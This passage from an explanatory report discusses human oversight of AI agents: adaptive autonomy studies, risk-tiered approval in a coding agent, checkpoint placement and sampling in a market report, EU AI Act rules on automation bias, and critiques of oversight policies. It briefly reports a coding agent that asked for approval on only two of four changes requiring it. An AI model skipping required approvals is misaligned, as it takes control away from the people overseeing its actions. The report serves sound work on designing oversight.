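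### Changing the agent's autonomy with the situation

Asking for approval less often could reduce approval fatigue, provided the agent still asks when it matters. Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration*, where 50 people played an office game with an AI agent that involved sorting books, filing documents and answering the door to deliveries. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could fetch their labels, so neither could do the whole job alone.

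The researchers randomly assigned each person an agent that either kept one of four levels of autonomy or changed its level during the game. The agent that changed levels acted alone when it was confident or when a delay would mean missing a delivery. It proposed an action when it was less sure, and asked for instructions when it was very unsure what the person needed. It also considered whether it or the person could do a task better, and whether its plan would require the person to change theirs. Each person played three eight-minute rounds.

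| What the agent did | Average team score | Questions and suggestions per round |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for commands | 206 | 0 |
| Asked what to do | 197 | 73 |
| Proposed an action and waited for approval | 203 | 38 |
| Acted, then informed the person | 211 | 5 |
| Changed its level with the situation | 220 | 21 |

The agent that asked what to do asked a question roughly every seven seconds, and people answered only 27% of them. The agent that adapted asked far less often, and its team scored highest. But none of the differences in score was statistically significant, and only ten people worked with each version.

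The comments are more informative about what people will tolerate. People whose agent waited for approval wanted it to sort books and answer the door without asking. People also disliked suggestions to change what they were doing, and one complained of being asked to answer the door when already on the way. An analyst might be just as annoyed by an agent that interrupts their reading of a filing to suggest a different order of work, even if the suggestion is right.

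Salikutluk and colleagues measured the team's score and people's opinions of the agent, but not whether people caught more of its errors. When the fully autonomous agent fetched a label of the wrong colour, people often changed their plan to use it. That made sense in the game, but it could be dangerous in a report, where an analyst might adjust the argument to fit a wrong figure.

Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, sorts its actions by risk. It carries out low-risk actions silently and lists them in a summary at the end, carries out moderately risky ones with a one-line notice, and stops for approval only before the riskiest. Software outside the language model enforces absolute limits, such as never editing a particular folder. In the test where Claude Code asked about only two of the four changes that required approval, Hedwig asked about all four, as well as two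 that didn't require it. With a simulated developer who wanted no interruptions, Hedwig still asked four times.

An agent must estimate risk before it can adapt to it, and its own confidence can be a poor guide, as it was for GPT-5-mini. The consequences of an action are often easier to identify in advance. For example, an agent may fail to detect an error in its market-size estimate, but a developer can program it to treat every email to a client as irreversible.

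### Where to put checkpoints in the market report

A checkpoint helps most just before an error would spread. In a market analysis, for example, the definition of a sale affects the market size, which affects the forecast and the recommendation. An analyst who finds a wrong definition at the start can correct it in one sentence. If they find it only at the end, the agent may need just minutes to recalculate everything, but the analyst has to reread thirty pages.

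Suppose the market-size estimate has a 10% chance of being wrong, and finding the error before the forecast saves three hours of rereading and repair. Checking at that point instead of at the end then saves 18 minutes on average. The checkpoint is worthwhile if stopping the agent and returning to the report takes the analyst less time than that. It is worth more if a finished draft would make the analyst less willing to question the estimate.

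How thoroughly to check depends on the damage an error would do and whether anyone could undo it:

| Part of the report | Damage if it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the market | Changes almost every later figure | Yes, at a cost that grows with the draft | Writes it before the agent starts |
| Market-size estimate | Changes the forecast and the recommendation | Yes, until the client acts on it | Checks it in full against the filings, before the forecast |
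| Choice of trend | Could reverse the recommendation | Yes, until the client acts on it | Writes down a choice first, then has the agent run both options |
| 200 details about competitors | Usually small | Yes, with a correction | Samples 30 |
| Formatting and reference list | Very small | Yes | Delegates outright |
| Sending the report or buying data | Could be large | Often not | Approves each action, with software that blocks it until then |

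Sampling shows whether the agent is generally careless, but it is a poor way to find one particular error. If a share *p* of the details is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one error is about

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 5% of the details are wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of containing an error. If 2% are wrong, the chance is only 45%. An analyst who finds no errors in 30 details can conclude with reasonable confidence that fewer than about 10% are wrong. That level of assurance is good enough for competitors' founding dates but not for the market size, which the analyst should always check. If the sample does contain an error, the analyst should find out why and check the other details that could have gone wrong in the same way.

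Under this plan, the analyst stops four or five times instead of sixty, each time for a definite task such as writing a definition or tracing a figure. That should also make supervising less dull than clicking "approve", although nobody has tested this combination of remedies. The plan still relies on the analyst to judge correctly how much damage an error could do. For example, a wrong founding date may seem harmless, but it matters if someone uses the date to work out which batteries are out of warranty.

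### Human oversight as a legal duty

The law can require people to supervise AI even where an employer would prefer to delegate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. Providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, overrule its output, stop it, and remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. An agent that writes market reports would not normally be high-risk.

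These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments made that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 of the Act is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it places the duty to address this bias on the provider, who controls the system's interface and instructions. But the bias occurs at the organisation using the system (the deployer), which controls causes such as overseers' workload, fatigue and accountability.

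The Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but that duty doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is plausible to read the two duties together, so that deployers must also address the causes of automation bias that they control. Under that reading, a hospital that gives a doctor 30 seconds per scan could be in breach even if the software displays a perfect warning.

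Awareness is also a modest aim, since people who had only heard that the alarm system could fail made more omission errors than those who had seen it fail. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply just by adding a sentence about automation bias to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including people's tendency to reject good advice. Providers who fear penalties only for overreliance have a reason to design systems that make people overcorrect.

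Proving a breach would be hard. One wrong decision doesn't show automation bias, since a careful person can make the same mistake. Experts could look for signs such as approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the case. For some decisions, people also disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% required by the provider's own fairness test. An overseer could still judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law need not use that test.

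Testing overseers with planted errors would avoid some of these problems, because the testers would know the right answers and could collect many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be ideal, but they doubt that lawmakers would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system.

They also identify a gap in the Act's coverage. A provider can decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then doesn't apply, even though a system meant only to support people can heavily influence them.

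European data protection law is stricter about influence. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even if an employee formally approves or refuses the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. The court's approach resembles the stricter test of steering, which is whether the result would have been different if the AI had favoured the other option.

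### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that most had two serious flaws. First, people are generally unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overruling it at the right times. Second, requiring oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person can get the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

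Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the case before the agency could go ahead. Under such a rule, a welfare office that wanted to use an unreliable fraud detector would have to show that caseworkers catch the false alerts, rather than just promise that a caseworker would read every alert.

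One reply is that human checks also serve purposes other than accuracy. Someone refused a loan may want to tell a person that the bank has confused them with someone else, hear the reasons for the refusal and have the decision changed. Where European data protection law allows fully automated decisions based on a contract or consent, it gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the result. A human check can also make someone responsible for the work. An analyst who signs the battery report promises to answer the client's questions about it, which is useful even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the analyst.

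This reply supports some kinds of human involvement much better than others. A clerk who approves 300 refusals a day before they go out gives applicants no chance to object and may not be able to explain any of them. An official who hears appeals can listen to the applicant and consider facts that the system never had. Appeals are also easier to review attentively, because there are fewer of them, each comes with a reason to suspect a mistake, and a larger share probably contain one. But many people never appeal, so a right to contest can't replace testing the system before an agency uses it.

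Similarly, it is fair to hold the analyst responsible for the market size figure if they had the filings, enough time and the authority to delay the report. If the firm gave them ten minutes to approve thirty pages, the client knows from the signature whom to blame but has little assurance that anyone checked the figures.
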